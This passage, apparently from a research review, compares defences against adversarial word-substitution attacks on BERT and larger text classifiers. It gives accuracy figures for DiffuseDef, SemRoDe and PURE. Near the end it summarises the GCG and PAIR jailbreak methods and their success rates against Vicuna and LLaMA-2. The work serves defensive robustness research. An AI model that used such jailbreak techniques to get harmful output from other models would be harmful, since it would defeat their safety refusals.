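The noise increases with the step number t, because a_t starts near 1 and then shrinks. The added network learns to predict ε from h_t and t. BERT and the classifier stay frozen during this stage.

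To classify a text, DiffuseDef makes ten copies of the text's representation and adds a little noise (standard deviation 0.01) to each. It then removes predicted noise over five steps, averages the ten results and passes the average to the classifier. The idea is that an attack shifts the representation in roughly the way noise does, so the denoiser should move it back towards the representations of clean texts.

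Li, Zhou and colleagues built DiffuseDef on FreeLB++, a version of FreeLB that allows larger perturbations. These are their accuracy percentages under TextFooler, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Model | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 10.2 (94.4) | 7.7 (93.3) |
| InfoBERT | 35.5 (95.0) | 29.2 (93.9) |
| FreeLB++ | 54.7 (95.0) | 44.2 (94.3) |
| DiffuseDef | 84.5 (94.8) | 82.1 (94.4) |

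InfoBERT is the only defence in these tests with an information bottleneck, and DiffuseDef beats it by about 50 points on both datasets. DisIB with FreeLB scored similarly high (87.7% and 84.6%), but the two papers constrained their attacks differently, so the two defences cannot be ranked from these figures.

Without adversarial training, DiffuseDef was still 80.3% accurate under TextFooler on AG News, 70 points above ordinary BERT. Neither BERT nor the classifier was trained against attacks in this version, so BERT computes the same features as it would without the defence. The denoiser might suppress some of them, but it is trained only on clean representations with random noise added, and nothing in that training identifies which features an attacker can reverse.

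It is harder to judge how much of this is real robustness. After an attack, the distance between the clean and altered representations was 10.66 with DiffuseDef and 12.53 with FreeLB++, a reduction of only 15%. Li, Zhou and colleagues say that randomness in the representation makes the scores uncertain and vulnerable words harder to find, the effect AdvFooler relies on. But averaging the ten copies makes the scores less random, and it raised accuracy from 64.2% to 84.5%. If the defence worked only by confusing the attack, averaging should have lowered accuracy. Averaging may have helped partly by preventing the chance errors that count against a noisy classifier.

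White-box attacks also did more damage on AG News and IMDB. Under SemAttack, which optimises changes to the embeddings, DiffuseDef's accuracy on IMDB was 28.2%, compared with 3.4% for FreeLB++ and 1.3% for BERT. This is a substantial gain, but the accuracy is still far below the 82.1% DiffuseDef reached under TextFooler. Li, Zhou and colleagues mention attacks designed for DiffuseDef as a possible future risk. An attack that averaged many queries, or held the noise fixed, would show how much the randomness contributes to DiffuseDef's robustness.

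### Aligning clean and attacked text

SemRoDe uses attacked texts, as DTRL does, but has no second branch to put the signs of an attack in. It trains BERT to give clean and attacked texts the same overall distribution of representations. Its loss is the ordinary cross-entropy plus λ times a distance between the two distributions, the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = average k(c, c′) + average k(a, a′) − 2 · average k(c, a)

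Here c and c′ represent clean texts, a and a′ represent attacked ones, and k is a similarity score that is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as the vectors move apart. If clean texts resemble attacked ones as much as they resemble each other, the terms cancel and the distance is zero.

Formento and colleagues compared several uses of TextFooler's adversarial examples on MR.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | TextFooler (%) | PWWS (%) | BERT-ATTACK (%) |
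|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.0 | 13.8 | 21.2 | 32.6 |
| Adversarial data augmentation | 85.6 | 11.8 | 21.0 | 31.6 |
| InfoBERT | 82.6 | 19.6 | 31.4 | 34.6 |
| FreeLB++ | 84.2 | 16.4 | 26.6 | 32.4 |
| SemRoDe | 85.8 | 39.0 | 37.8 | 44.6 |

Augmentation did not help, while alignment nearly tripled accuracy under TextFooler. The gains also held under other attacks. SemRoDe was 37.8% accurate under PWWS after training on TextFooler's examples and 37.0% after training on PWWS's own. This is better evidence of transfer than DTRL's uneven results, though the two papers' scores can't be compared directly. Under TextBugger on MR, undefended BERT scored 5.8% in Formento and colleagues' tests and 24.4% in Zhao and Mao's, so the attacks differed.

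Zhao and Mao's plot showed that DTRL's kept branch still grouped texts by whether they had been attacked. SemRoDe's alignment penalises this grouping directly, but it may not discard useful non-robust features. If an attacker always flips a feature, the overall distribution can stay the same, so the classifier can keep using that feature. The similar term in Yang and colleagues' method for images has the same weakness. Formento and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of SemRoDe, which ignores classes and so may align attacked reviews of one class with clean reviews of the other.

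Not every way of bringing the representations together works. When Formento and colleagues replaced the maximum mean discrepancy with L2 distance, accuracy under TextFooler was 8.0%, lower than with no defence. Two other measures of the distance between distributions gave 21.0% and 28.6%. SemRoDe most plausibly removes BERT's unusual reaction to the odd words that attacks introduce, rather than the predictive words that attacks replace.

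### Does robustness cost clean accuracy?

Useful non-robust features predict the label, so discarding them should make a classifier less accurate on clean text. *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement* (2020), a paper on image classifiers, separates robust from non-robust features. Unlike DTRL and DisIB, it keeps the non-robust ones because they help clean accuracy.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. In the earlier two-feature example, using the brittle feature gains 5 points of accuracy on clean text and loses 85 on attacked text, so it raises overall accuracy if fewer than about one text in 18 is attacked. Attacks are constant for a spam filter but may never occur for a tool that sorts a company's own archive.

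Adversarial training lowered Ilyas and colleagues' clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 images by more than 4 points. The text defences mostly lose less than a point, and some gain. DiffuseDef lost 0.2 points on AG News relative to FreeLB++, and SemRoDe lost 0.2 on MR. PURE lost more. Its accuracy fell by 1.2 points on SST-2, 2.6 on SICK (an entailment dataset) and 3.5 on a set of customer reviews, though it did not fall on MR. Wang, Xiao and colleagues attribute such losses to useful information in the direction that PURE removes.

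The small losses in clean accuracy could mean that text has little trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Language is redundant, so a classifier that treats "slow" and "unhurried" alike loses almost no accuracy. The small losses could also mean that the defences have discarded few useful features. The results on short reviews fit this second explanation better, since TextFooler still fools most of the defended classifiers most of the time. A classifier that had discarded every feature an attacker can reverse would be much harder to fool, and only the clean accuracy of such a classifier would show how much those features had contributed.

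### Larger language models

Nearly all of these results come from BERT and models of similar size. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most text defences were developed for conventional models such as sentence classifiers. Larger models might not need these defences, because Cheng and colleagues, citing earlier work, say that large language models can often cope with simple word edits that fool smaller models.

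That may hold for large models that answer a prompt, but fine-tuning a newer model as a classifier doesn't guarantee it. Wang, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned a version of the 2024 language model Qwen2.5 with fewer than a billion parameters. It was 93.5% accurate on clean SST-2 sentences and 5.7% under TextFooler, where it did slightly worse than BERT. Under TextBugger and PWWS, it did only 3 to 4 points better than BERT.

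*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen2.5 models of many sizes and attacked them with GCG, which uses gradients to search for a string of tokens that changes the output. Larger classifiers were not reliably more robust. Larger Qwen2.5 models seemed more robust on IMDB and on a task about harmful text, but not on spam detection, and larger Pythia models were no more robust on a task about word length. When Qwen2.5 instead had to refuse harmful requests, larger versions were consistently more robust. GCG's strings need not preserve meaning or even be words, so these results don't show how the same classifiers would handle synonyms or misspellings.

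*PromptRobust* (2023) altered the instructions given to language models and found no clear link between model size and robustness. T5-large, the smallest model in the comparison, was about as robust as ChatGPT. Further training seemed to matter more than size, since the chat version of Llama 2 withstood the attacks better than the base version of the same size. All the models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not apply to current ones.

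PURE also works less well on Qwen2.5. Removing the leading direction raised accuracy under TextFooler from 5.7% to only 9.1%. Removing three directions raised it to 13.2% but lowered clean accuracy by 2.3 points, and removing five raised it to 13.7% but lowered clean accuracy by 5.8 points. Wang, Xiao and colleagues suggest that attacks on generative models affect several directions instead of one. A defence that works on BERT may therefore depend on an arrangement of features specific to BERT.

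A brief literature search found only one test of a separation method on large language models, in which Xu and colleagues used DisIB to block jailbreaks of Vicuna and LLaMA-2. Besides GCG, they tried PAIR, an attack in which one language model rewrites a harmful request until another complies. PAIR succeeded 88% of the time against undefended Vicuna, 84% with the IB layer and 78% with DisIB. For LLaMA-2, the rates were 18%, 18% and 14%. Every success rate they report is an even number, which is consistent with 50 test prompts. If they used 50, DisIB beat the IB layer by only one to three prompts in each test. The prompts also ask a model to produce harmful text, so the results are weak evidence about whether separation would protect a modern text classifier from a changed word.
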